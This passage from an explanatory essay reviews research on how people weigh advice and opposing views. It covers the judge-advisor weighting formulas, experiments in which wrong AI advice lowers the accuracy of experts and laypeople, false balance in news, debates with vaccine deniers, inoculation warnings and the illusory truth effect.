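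He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he learns nothing from being convinced and should keep his prior. In signal detection terms, his discriminability for these arguments is close to zero. This is the extreme form of the amateur's case, in which her probability is 90% both before and after she hears the argument.

The Bayesian defence supports ignoring the argument after hearing it, but it justifies not hearing it at all only if he also expects that listening will waste his time or that he will be persuaded anyway. His experience with Velikovsky gives him reason to expect to be persuaded. Alexander thinks most people are in this position on most subjects, since politicians and salesmen could talk them into anything, and that they are wise to reject whatever sounds weird.

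Unlike Fantl and Battaly, who start by assuming that a person knows the answer, Alexander starts from his record of being convinced by arguments that cannot all be right. He could discover this without knowing which of them was wrong, so a person who doesn't know the answer can use the same test. She can read good advocates for several incompatible views and notice whether she believes each one in turn. If she does, her conviction on that subject, including any she had before she started reading, is weak evidence that she is right.

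She can use the test to decide when to distrust her own judgment, but not whom to trust instead. Alexander defers to academic archaeologists, so he has to assume that they are better than he is at telling good arguments from bad ones. He still trusts his own reasoning in most areas and reserves this policy for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about".

He admits that the policy would be harmful if everyone adopted it. He thinks people who keep taking strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. But they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong and make others willing to consider that. A layperson can safely defer to archaeologists about the Bronze Age only as long as some archaeologists are still willing to listen to arguments that they are wrong.

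## Giving advice more weight than it deserves

Scott Alexander learned from experience how easily arguments about ancient history convinced him. Psychologists measure the influence of other people's opinions in a more controlled way, by showing a participant another person's answer without any argument for it. Any harm then comes from how much weight the participant gives the answer, not from how well someone defended it.

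### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the usual steps. The judge first estimates some quantity alone, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate, which is often just a number from a computer or an earlier participant. Finally, she gives a second estimate and is free to repeat the first.

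The weight of advice is how far she moved, as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she first says 400 km, the adviser says 600 km, and she settles on 460 km, the weight is 60/200, or 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 400 km and 1 if she had adopted the adviser's figure.

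### When advice makes an estimate worse

Whether she should have moved depends on how accurate the two people are. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) analyses the simplest case, in which the two people's errors are independent and neither person tends to guess too high or too low.

Error variance is a person's average squared error. Set the judge's at 1 and call the adviser's *k*, so an adviser with *k* = 4 typically makes errors twice as large as hers. If she moves a fraction *w* toward the advice, her final error is (1 − *w*) times her own error plus *w* times the adviser's. Since the errors are independent, her final error variance is

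(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*k*

The advice helps only if this is below 1. Expanding the square and rearranging gives

*k* < (2 − *w*) / *w*

| Weight given to the advice | Advice hurts if *k* is above | Adviser's typical error at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 times the judge's |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 times the judge's |
| 0.2 | 9 | 3 times the judge's |

The final error is smallest when *w* = 1/(1 + *k*), and the advice makes the judge less accurate if she gives it more than twice that weight. An adviser as accurate as the judge deserves a weight of 0.5, so even if she adopts his answer outright, she does no worse on average than she would alone. An adviser with *k* = 9 deserves a weight of 0.1, and his advice makes her less accurate above 0.2. Even perfect weighting of his advice would cut her error variance by only 10%, while averaging her estimate with his would multiply it by 2.5.

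The best weight is never exactly zero, which agrees with Good's theorem that free evidence cannot hurt an ideal Bayesian. But for someone who always moves a fixed fraction of the way toward advice, the same advice can go from helpful to harmful as she becomes better informed. Suppose a beginner always moves 30% of the way toward an adviser who is as accurate as she is. The advice lowers her error variance by 42%. She then studies until her typical error is a third of what it was. The adviser's error variance is now nine times hers (*k* = 9), and the advice raises her error variance by 30%.

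The assumptions that errors are unbiased and independent can both fail. If the judge is unbiased but the adviser is not, the square of his bias counts toward *k*. An adviser has *k* = 10 if his random errors are as large as the judge's and he also overshoots, on average, by three times her typical error.

Correlated errors make advice less useful because the adviser tends to repeat the judge's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

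(1 − ρ√*k*) / (1 + *k* − 2ρ√*k*)

If the judge's and adviser's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three limits in the table fall from 3, 5.7 and 9 to 1.7, 2.2 and 2.6. At *k* = 4 the best weight is zero, and for an even worse adviser it is negative, so the judge should move away from his answer. An evaluator who has already read everything her adviser has read is likely to share some of his errors, so she should be more cautious than the formula for independent errors implies.

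### How much weight people give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. What people knew about the adviser was the only factor that independently predicted how far they moved. Their own age, gender and culture made no difference.

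People also learn from an adviser's record. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, describe an experiment in which Yaniv and Kleinberger randomly paired judges with a good or a poor adviser on general-knowledge questions. The judges were not told which kind they had, but they saw the correct answers as they went along. They gave the good adviser an average weight of 0.52 and the poor one 0.26. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked people to count coins in photographs. The weights were 0.51 for an adviser described as trained and 0.20 for an untrained one.

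So people do tell good advisers from bad ones, but they adjust too little. The weight that advice deserves can be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while these averages all lie between 0.20 and 0.52. If errors are independent, giving advice a weight of 0.26 makes the judge less accurate once the adviser's typical error is more than about 2.6 times the judge's.

The average weight that judges give to advice also understates the risk of using it. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which judges chose one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases and averaged them in about a fifth. A judge who can't tell which estimate is better might keep her own 70% of the time and adopt the adviser's 30% of the time. Her average weight on the advice is 0.3, but if the adviser's error variance is *k* times hers, choosing this way multiplies her error variance by 0.7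 + 0.3*k*, so the advice hurts whenever the adviser is less accurate than she is. If she instead moved 30% of the way toward the adviser's estimate every time, the advice would hurt only when *k* exceeded 5.7.

In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, told judges that the advice they would see was useless, yet the judges still shifted their estimates toward it. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward any number they have just seen. They found that this effect was equally strong whatever the quality of the advice.

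People may also take bad advice for social reasons. Harvey and Fischer, cited by Treffenstädt, suggest that judges give advice token weight to keep advisers willing to help. But Schultze and colleagues found that the shift toward the advice remained after they accounted for any deliberate use of it. A judge who has decided to ignore an adviser may therefore still need to avoid seeing the adviser's answer.

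### The evidence that people underuse advice

Most researchers in this field have worried about the opposite mistake, egocentric discounting, in which people give too much weight to their own opinion. When judge and adviser come from the same population, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, but the typical judge gives it about 0.3. Bailey and colleagues and Pálfi and colleagues both describe this as a loss of accuracy that people could have avoided just by giving the advice more weight.

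Both findings are correct because they concern different advisers. A judge who gives every adviser a weight of 0.3 gives too little to those with *k* below 2.3 and too much to those with *k* above it. Most experiments pair people of similar ability, so judges in most of them underuse advice. When a well-informed judge has a poor adviser, the right weight is close to zero, so even a modest weight is too much.

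She could protect herself by giving advice less weight as she learns more, and people do this to some extent. In another of Wang and Du's studies, participants gave advice a weight of 0.45 when the photographs of coins were blurred and 0.36 when they were clear. Bednarik and Schultze also show that a judge who can only roughly estimate *k* usually does better by using that estimate than by always averaging. If she can only average or choose one answer, she should average unless she thinks one person's error variance is at least three times the other's, in which case she should choose the answer from the person with the lower variance.

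Taking advice can also have benefits beyond accuracy on the current question. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) point to learning as a neglected advantage. A judge who ignores a poor adviser today may miss something that would have improved her later estimates.

### Two advisers who disagree

A second adviser could reduce the harm from a bad one. If one overshoots and the other undershoots by the same amount, a judge can remove the bias by averaging their answers. This is one argument for hearing two opposing sides instead of one.

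Judges who already hold a view often fail to combine advice this way. Treffenstädt cites work by Yaniv and Milyavsky showing that judges with several advisers ignore the opinions furthest from their own. They may therefore discard an answer that would have cancelled the error in another. Yaniv (2012) describes how judges with prior opinions give all the other opinions together about the same weight, almost regardless of how many there are. Wang and Du mention an experiment in which people averaged two pieces of advice when they had no estimate of their own, but often ignored advice when they had one.

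Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested how people respond to visible conflict within AI advice. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI system's overall verdict. Half of them also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details, which agreed for half of the cars and clashed for the rest. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the separate verdicts agreed or clashed, which meant that people could not use agreement to tell when to trust the overall verdict.

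Seeing the separate verdicts made people accept correct advice more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) and reject wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The change came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people decided much as they would have without seeing them. In signal detection terms, agreement lowered people's criterion for accepting the advice without improving their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

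It can be reasonable to trust sources that agree, since outside such an experiment agreement often indicates accuracy. The experiment also differs from a debate because participants saw an overall verdict, which showed how the system had resolved the conflict. But Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on an AI system after a second opinion directly contradicted it, whether the system was right or wrong. The disagreement made them more sceptical without helping them find the error.

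### Wrong AI advice

Misleading AI advice can make even experienced professionals less accurate. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses public datasets, including one in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgments, first alone and then again after seeing AI advice. The advice was misleading in five cases, and in those cases their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. In a similar study, 244 people without professional training judged art, and their accuracy on the five misleading cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0%.

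The professionals held on to their own judgments more firmly than the participants in the art study. When the AI was wrong, they kept 85% of their correct first answers, compared with 67% in the art study. They also gained less when it was right, correcting 10% of their mistakes, compared with 31%. In the art study, the participants who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was correct.

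These losses come only from cases where the AI was wrong, so they don't measure the overall effect of having it. The same rates imply that a dermatology participant would roughly break even if her first answers were wrong on about 19% of the other 19 cases, and would gain if they were wrong more often. Misleading advice also doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In a trip-planning study that Liu also reanalysed, accuracy on the misleading cases fell only from 47.3% to 45.7%.

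The harm can be much greater when good advice turns bad. In a chess experiment, the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. The share of good moves that players finally chose fell from 69.6% before the change to 20.8% in the next five trials, and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop. The players had learned to trust the AI and were slow to stop.

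Teaching people to judge their own ability better might not keep them from following wrong advice. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made participants' assessments of their own performance more accurate, but Liu found it did not improve their answers when the AI was wrong.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Most advice experiments require an answer, but in practice an evaluator can often decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people that option in five experiments. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

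In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The AI group also gave fewer correct answers. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, access to the AI must have made participants miss at least two-thirds of the questions they would have answered correctly alone. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI.

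In three of the experiments, some participants won ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among people with AI, this incentive raised the share of correct answers from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the 27–33% that people with the same incentive reached without AI. Participants with the incentive also asked for advice less often when they could choose, but unrequested AI advice still sharply reduced "I don't know" answers.

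Participants deferred far more than the usual weight of about 0.3 would suggest. One possible reason is that they did not have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. The experiments show that people can give up correct answers even when they are free to reject the advice or give no answer. They don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the questions were unusual and, as Marcoccia and colleagues note, several stronger models often answered all but the hardest one correctly.

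### The doctor, the AI or both

Radiologists are a harder test, because they have expertise and often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. In some cases, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of disease, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

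The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions improved accuracy when the radiologist was unsure or the AI was confident that the patient did not have the condition. They reduced it when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent or the AI was uncertain. Clinical history slightly improved accuracy on average.

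Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first, a familiar one, is giving the AI too little weight. In their best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where a perfect reasoner would give each a weight of 1. The researchers show that this mistake cannot explain the harm, because someone who only underweights the AI still adjusts her judgment in the right direction and so never does worse than she would alone.

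The second mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when the AI and the radiologist looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and a faint shadow leads the AI to report a 30% chance of it. The radiologist has already noticed the shadow, recognised it as harmless and put the chance at 5%. If the AI had separate evidence, its higher figure would be a reason to raise her estimate. But its figure is based on the shadow she has already considered, so raising her estimate may make it less accurate.

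In 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent would have meant adjusting in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction made the radiologists less accurate in those cases. An evaluator can therefore give good advice too little weight overall and still be less accurate for hearing it. This is another effect of correlated errors, and it is most likely to affect someone who has already studied the evidence behind the advice.

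The researchers then calculated whether the radiologist, the AI, or the radiologist with the AI's help should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 and varied the cost of missing a condition. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists do better than the AI when its prediction is uncertain, but that is also when seeing the prediction misleads them.

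Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, has argued for a similar division of labour in practice. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for clearly separating the roles of AI systems and radiologists.

The exact shares depend on this AI system, which dates from 2019 and takes only the X-ray as input, and on how these radiologists used it. With its help, 48% of them improved. The researchers repeated the calculation for ideal Bayesians, who would combine the two sources correctly. With such readers, if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, and the radiologist would see its prediction in all the others.

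## Adding opposing comments to complete information

A radiologist who looks at an AI system's prediction might find something she missed in the X-ray. Readers can often learn much less from the opinions in news reports. Suppose a reporter writes that 97 out of 100 climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, and then quotes one scientist from each side. The reader already knows that a few scientists disagree, so hearing from one of them should hardly change her estimate of what scientists think.

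Critics use the term "false balance" for giving two positions equal space when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether it distorts people's judgments even when they have a full count of expert opinions. Everyone in his experiments saw this count, and some also read one comment from each side.

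### Film critics

In three online studies, participants estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, that the review site Metacritic had given ten films. Koehler removed the titles and names. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Critics had largely agreed that five of the films were good and disagreed about the other five, which scored just under 50. One group also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

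Koehler used a measure much like d′: how far apart each participant rated the good and mediocre films, relative to the overall spread of the participant's ratings. In all three studies, people who read the opposing excerpts separated the films less well than people who saw only the counts. In the table, *d* is the difference between these two groups in standard deviations.

| | Study 1a | Study 1b | Study 1c |
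|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed, all groups | 184 | 275 | 281 |
| Loss of separation (*d*) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Average gap between good and mediocre films, counts only | 35.4 points | 33.2 points | 35.1 points |
| Average gap, counts and opposing excerpts | 34.3 points | 32.8 points | 30.5 points |

The effects were small. On the original 100-point scale, the excerpts narrowed the gap by about a point or less in the first two studies and by almost five points in the third. In the third study, Koehler made participants rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, so they could not skip the excerpts. He suggests that false balance could do more harm in real news, where a vivid quotation may attract more attention than a background statement about what most experts think.

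The evidence that people became less accurate is weaker. Koehler also measured how far the estimates were from the real scores, and the excerpts significantly increased this error only in Study 1a. In Study 1c, the error was larger with the excerpts only after he removed four comparison-group participants who had used the scale oddly, and even then not significantly. He also excluded anyone who barely separated the good films from the mediocre ones. If the excerpts badly confused some people, this rule may have removed them and hidden part of the effect.

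Participants in these studies couldn't calculate a film's exact score from the counts, because the site gives some critics more weight and the counts didn't show how positive each review was. The excerpts might therefore have contained a little useful information.

### Economists

In his second experiment, Koehler showed each of 393 people one of four statements about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading US economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On two of the statements, the economists largely agreed. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. On the other two, about automation and the minimum wage, no more than 40% agreed. Some participants also read two comments, one from an economist on each side.

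Participants estimated the probability that two randomly chosen panel members would share the same opinion. The percentages alone determine the answer, which is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, for the carbon tax and about 35% for the minimum wage. Yet people who read the comments distinguished less sharply between the agreed and the disputed issues. They also did so on a combined measure of how much the experts seemed to agree. Almost all of the change came from the agreed issues, where the comments led people to underestimate the agreement.

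People who read the comments also distinguished less sharply when asked whether the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Readers perceived similar agreement whether the percentages came before or after the comments, so they had not simply forgotten the figures.

Koehler asked participants to judge what the experts thought, not to give their own opinions. He also chose subjects on which most participants had neither expertise nor strong opinions. His results therefore show that opposing comments can distort how people read a complete summary of expert opinion, but they don't show that the comments would change an expert's own conclusion.

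### Why two comments can outweigh a count

Koehler designed the experiments only to detect the effect, but he offers several possible causes. One is that readers don't sufficiently discount a comment that someone picked because it presents an opposing view.

In the dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981, people who receive irrelevant information along with relevant information draw a weaker conclusion than they would from the relevant part alone. Averaging would produce this effect. Suppose two people start out undecided about a claim. One is an ideal Bayesian, who multiplies the odds that each piece of evidence supports. The other converts each piece into a probability and averages the probabilities.

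| Evidence received | Ideal Bayesian | Averager |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, 9 to 1 in favour | 90% | 90% |
| The same, plus irrelevant evidence, 1 to 1 | 90% | 70% |
| The same, plus weak evidence, 1.5 to 1 in favour | 93% | 75% |

In the last row, the averager becomes less confident because she heard a weak argument for the right answer. If two opposing comments cancel out, together they are irrelevant and could dilute the count in the same way.

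Koehler thinks dilution is a less likely cause of his results. In two of the film studies, another group read two excerpts from typical reviews, which also added little to the counts. He points out that the typical excerpts did not reduce separation the way the opposing excerpts did. But this group's results fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so dilution could still explain part of the effect.

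A third possible cause is that two opposing comments lead people to divide the question into two sides and shift their estimates toward an even split. Suppose readers give the true percentage a weight of four-fifths and an even split a weight of one-fifth. They would put agreement on the carbon tax at 84% instead of 93%, and on the minimum wage at 40% instead of 38%. This matches Koehler's results for the economists, where the comments mostly affected the issues with strong agreement. It also fits the films, since the excerpts lowered ratings of the good films more than those of the mediocre ones in all three studies.

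When two experts contradict each other, readers may also feel that nobody really knows and choose a less extreme answer. In Study 1c, people who had read opposing excerpts thought the critics agreed less overall than people who had seen only the counts did. They were also somewhat less confident in their own estimates, though this difference was not quite significant. Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Koehler cites an earlier experiment by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky in which people who saw arguments from both sides of a legal case made more accurate predictions than those who saw one side, but were less confident in them.

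That experiment differs from false balance because the second side of a legal case contains new information, so a reader who knows only one side has good reason to hear the other. A reader who already has the full count of opinions learns almost nothing from one more example of each opinion.

### Imagining more outcomes

People can lose accuracy in a similar way without hearing from anyone who disagrees. For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes generally forecast better. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayesian updating required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

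Tetlock also tried an exercise that consultants often recommend as a cure for overconfidence. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and those of the foxes added up to 2.09.

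Forecasters usually fix this by scaling the probabilities down until they sum to 100%, but that doesn't restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that Canada will stay together. She then considers five ways it might break up and gives each a 12% chance, for a total of 60%. Her probabilities now add up to 140%, and after scaling she is only 57% sure that Canada will stay together. In Tetlock's exercise, scaling left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

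According to Econlib (2006), the exercise led experts to give higher probabilities to events that did not happen, and the foxes who specialised in the topic made this mistake most. Hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that their scores did not change.

The exercise gave experts more possibilities to think about but no new evidence about which were likely. Openness helped foxes when events gave them a reason to change their minds, but hurt them when they had only imagined scenarios to respond to. This gives some support to Fantl's view that a closed mind can protect what a person knows, although the hedgehogs were less accurate to begin with.

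### From expert opinion to personal belief

A reader could misjudge how far experts agree without changing her own view, and research on climate reporting has looked at both effects. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) had people read claims that contradict the scientific consensus on climate change. Readers then thought that experts agreed less, even if they had also read the consensus view. The contrarian's expertise, or lack of it, made no difference to this effect.

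In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp says that people who saw both sides also seemed less likely to think climate change was worth worrying about. He suggests that some people prefer the more comforting of two answers.

The effect on belief is harder to detect than the effect on perceived agreement. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) showed some Americans a mock news article that gave mainstream and contrarian climate scientists equal space. These readers estimated that 63.5% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, while people who read nothing estimated 68.9%. The correct figure is about 97%. Readers of the article were slightly less likely to accept human-caused warming, but the difference was not statistically significant.

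Directly disputing the consensus can do more damage. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people to estimate scientific agreement before and after reading one or more messages. A pie chart showing that 97% of climate scientists agree raised the average estimate by 19.7 points. A real petition, which claimed that over 31,000 American scientists saw no evidence of catastrophic warming, lowered it by 9.0 points. Among people who saw the chart and then the petition, the average estimate barely changed.

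If the two effects had simply added up, these people would have scored about 11 points higher. The petition seems to have lowered scores by about 20 points among people who had just learned the correct figure, more than twice the drop among people who hadn't. Their scores had more room to fall because the chart had brought them close to the truth. But the petition always came second, so part of its effect may also have come from being the last thing they read.

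In Cook and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who read about the 97% consensus before the balanced article still gave an average estimate of 86.1%. The researchers suggest this is because the article only implied disagreement by putting contrarians next to mainstream scientists, while the petition explicitly denied that there was a consensus. This would also help explain why Koehler's effects were so small. His opposing comments disputed whether a film was good or a policy would work, but gave readers no reason to distrust the count.

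### Debates with science deniers

In those experiments, the two sides did not answer each other. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, staged a television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease called dysomeria. A vaccine denier argued that the vaccine was unsafe and that people could not trust the health authorities. An advocate for vaccination then either answered or stayed silent. In all three of their experiments, viewers became less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to have it. The damage was smaller when the advocate answered, although the effect on willingness fell just short of statistical significance in the first experiment.

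Two of the same researchers had earlier run six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about this vaccine and one about climate change. Across all versions of the discussion, attitudes fell by an average of 0.32 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.21. Having the advocate take part improved the outcome by about half a standard deviation compared with leaving the denier unanswered. But in five of the six experiments, the discussion usually still did some harm overall, even with the advocate there.

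People were most favourable to the vaccine before any discussion, less favourable after a discussion in which an advocate answered a denier, and least favourable after hearing the denier alone. An advocate should therefore answer a denier who is going to speak anyway, but refuse to take part if refusing would cancel the event. An experiment that compared only the answered and unanswered versions would make the debate look protective, just as comparing AI debate only with consultancy can.

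This ordering comes from asking the same people before and after the discussion. None of the experiments included a group that answered twice without seeing a discussion, so some of the drop may have had other causes. A short text had told participants about dysomeria, including its symptoms and possible consequences, and that a vaccine was available and recommended. Someone who knew only this might reasonably become more cautious on hearing a safety concern. The researchers call the change "damage" because the denier used the same faulty arguments that people use against real vaccines.

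When no advocate was present, people who had already doubted the safety and effectiveness of vaccines fell 13 to 14 points further on a 100-point scale than people who had been confident in them. Answering the denier also seemed to help the doubters more, at least in their willingness to be vaccinated. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and call them only suggestive.

An advocate could answer with facts about the vaccine or by exposing the denier's technique, such as demanding that a medical product be 100% safe when none can be. Each answer reduced the damage by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Using both did not reliably work better than using one.

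### Stating the weight of evidence

Many journalists prefer to report dissent and say how much support it has. Koehler notes that the BBC Trust and the US broadcaster NPR advise reporters to make clear which view the weight of evidence supports. Rapp argues in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* that this matters because people often lack the time or skill to evaluate the evidence themselves.

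Some results are encouraging. When Imundo and Rapp's participants read a statement about the expert consensus after the contrarian claims, their estimates of expert agreement did not fall, and some of their beliefs and estimates improved. Koehler's participants, who had precise figures, were still affected, but only slightly. He also cites work by Dixon and colleagues in which figures about vaccine safety offset false balance more when shown with a photograph of scientists.

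Koehler suggested that showing comments in proportion to expert opinion might stop readers from drifting toward an even split. Schmid and colleagues tested a similar idea by varying the guests in the television discussion. Some viewers saw three advocates and three deniers, and others saw five advocates and one denier. The five-to-one panel did not reliably reduce the damage in any of the three experiments, even in the third, where every guest spoke, and even though more than 80% of viewers could recall how many advocates there had been. However, the researchers measured attitudes to the vaccine, so the larger majority may have changed what viewers thought of expert opinion without changing what they wanted to do.

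A more recent test was also disappointing. Kause and Schmid (2025), in *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, had 1,020 people in Germany read a denier's arguments about the dysomeria vaccine. Some first saw a graph showing that 90% of doctors recommended it, some read an advocate's answers, some saw both and some saw neither. Neither the graph nor the answers, alone or together, made a significant difference to how convincing people found the denier or how willing they were to be vaccinated. The denier's average rating for convincingness, on a seven-point scale, was 4.25 among people who saw neither and 4.03 among those who saw both. The researchers could rule out effects as large as 0.35 standard deviations, the smallest they had decided beforehand was worth detecting.

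One reason may be that many people did not take in the graph. Only 55% of those who saw it correctly reported the 90% figure when asked what share of doctors would recommend the vaccine. When Kause and Schmid dropped the rest from the analysis, the remaining graph viewers were more willing to be vaccinated than people who hadn't seen the graph. But this is no longer a fair experiment, because it compares people who noticed and accepted the message with everyone in the other groups, including those who would have ignored it.

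### Warning people in advance

Another remedy is inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and refutes an example in advance. In van der Linden and colleagues' study, people who saw the consensus chart and a short warning before the petition ended 6.5 points above where they started. A longer warning raised this to 12.7 points, about two-thirds of the benefit of the chart without the petition. The longer warning addressed the petition itself, pointing out that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Because it worked partly by answering a particular claim, it may not protect people against others.

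Cook and colleagues tested a more general warning, which explained how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public. People who read it before the balanced climate article estimated scientific agreement at 70.0%, close to the 68.9% estimated by people who had read nothing. The warning undid the article's harm but helped much less than stating the consensus, which produced an estimate of 86.1%. Combining the two produced an estimate of 83.9%, no improvement over the consensus statement alone.

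Before the discussion, Schmid and colleagues explained false balance to viewers without saying whether the discussion would be an example of it. In two experiments, this warning reduced the damage to people's intentions and to their confidence in the vaccine. It protected their attitudes in the first experiment but not significantly in the second. All these benefits were small, and smaller than the benefit of having an advocate answer the denier.

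A warning might help people tell misleading arguments from sound ones, or it might only make them more suspicious. Researchers disagree about which of these effects the online game Bad News has. Measuring d′ and the criterion separately requires showing people both misleading and sound material. In Schmid and colleagues' experiments, the only criticism of the vaccine came from deniers using misleading arguments. Viewers who had only become wary of anyone criticising a vaccine would therefore have looked as well protected as viewers who saw what was wrong with the arguments.

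In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, the warning about staged debates lowered people's trust in contrarian scientists but left their trust in mainstream climate scientists almost unchanged. If the warning had made people suspicious in general, it should have lowered both. But it described how an industry had used a fake debate to hide a scientific consensus, so readers may just have learned which side to distrust.

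In their second experiment, some people received a warning about fake experts but did not see the misleading material, which was the same petition that van der Linden and colleagues used. Without the warning, average estimates of scientific agreement were 54.5% for people who had not seen the petition and 44.5% for people who had. With the warning, the averages were 50.4% without the petition and 51.6% with it. The warning therefore seemed to improve estimates by about 7 points when the petition followed and to worsen them by about 4 points when it did not.

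These differences could be due to chance, since neither the warning's average effect nor its interaction with the petition was statistically significant. If they were real, and if the warning made estimates less accurate by the same amount whenever no misleading material followed, it would improve people's estimates on average only if such material followed more than about 37% of the time.

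## Accepting false claims despite knowing better

Koehler's readers had the full count of expert opinion in front of them. Evaluators more often rely on memory, and a fact they know helps only if it comes to mind when they judge the claim. Most people know that the Pacific is the largest ocean, but someone who isn't thinking about that fact can read that the Atlantic is the largest without objecting.

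### Repeated claims

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting some statements are. They then judge whether each statement on a longer list, which mixes old and new ones, is true. They call the old statements true more often, even the false ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, which psychologists call fluency, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

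Repeating a claim can make people more willing to accept it, even when it contradicts a fact they know. Researchers had long assumed that repetition had this effect only when people didn't know the answer. Lisa Fazio and her co-authors tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using statements about both well-known and obscure facts. They gauged what participants knew from existing figures on how many people know each fact and from a test at the end of the study. Repetition had a similar effect on both kinds of statement. The researchers used the term "knowledge neglect" for accepting claims that contradict what one knows.

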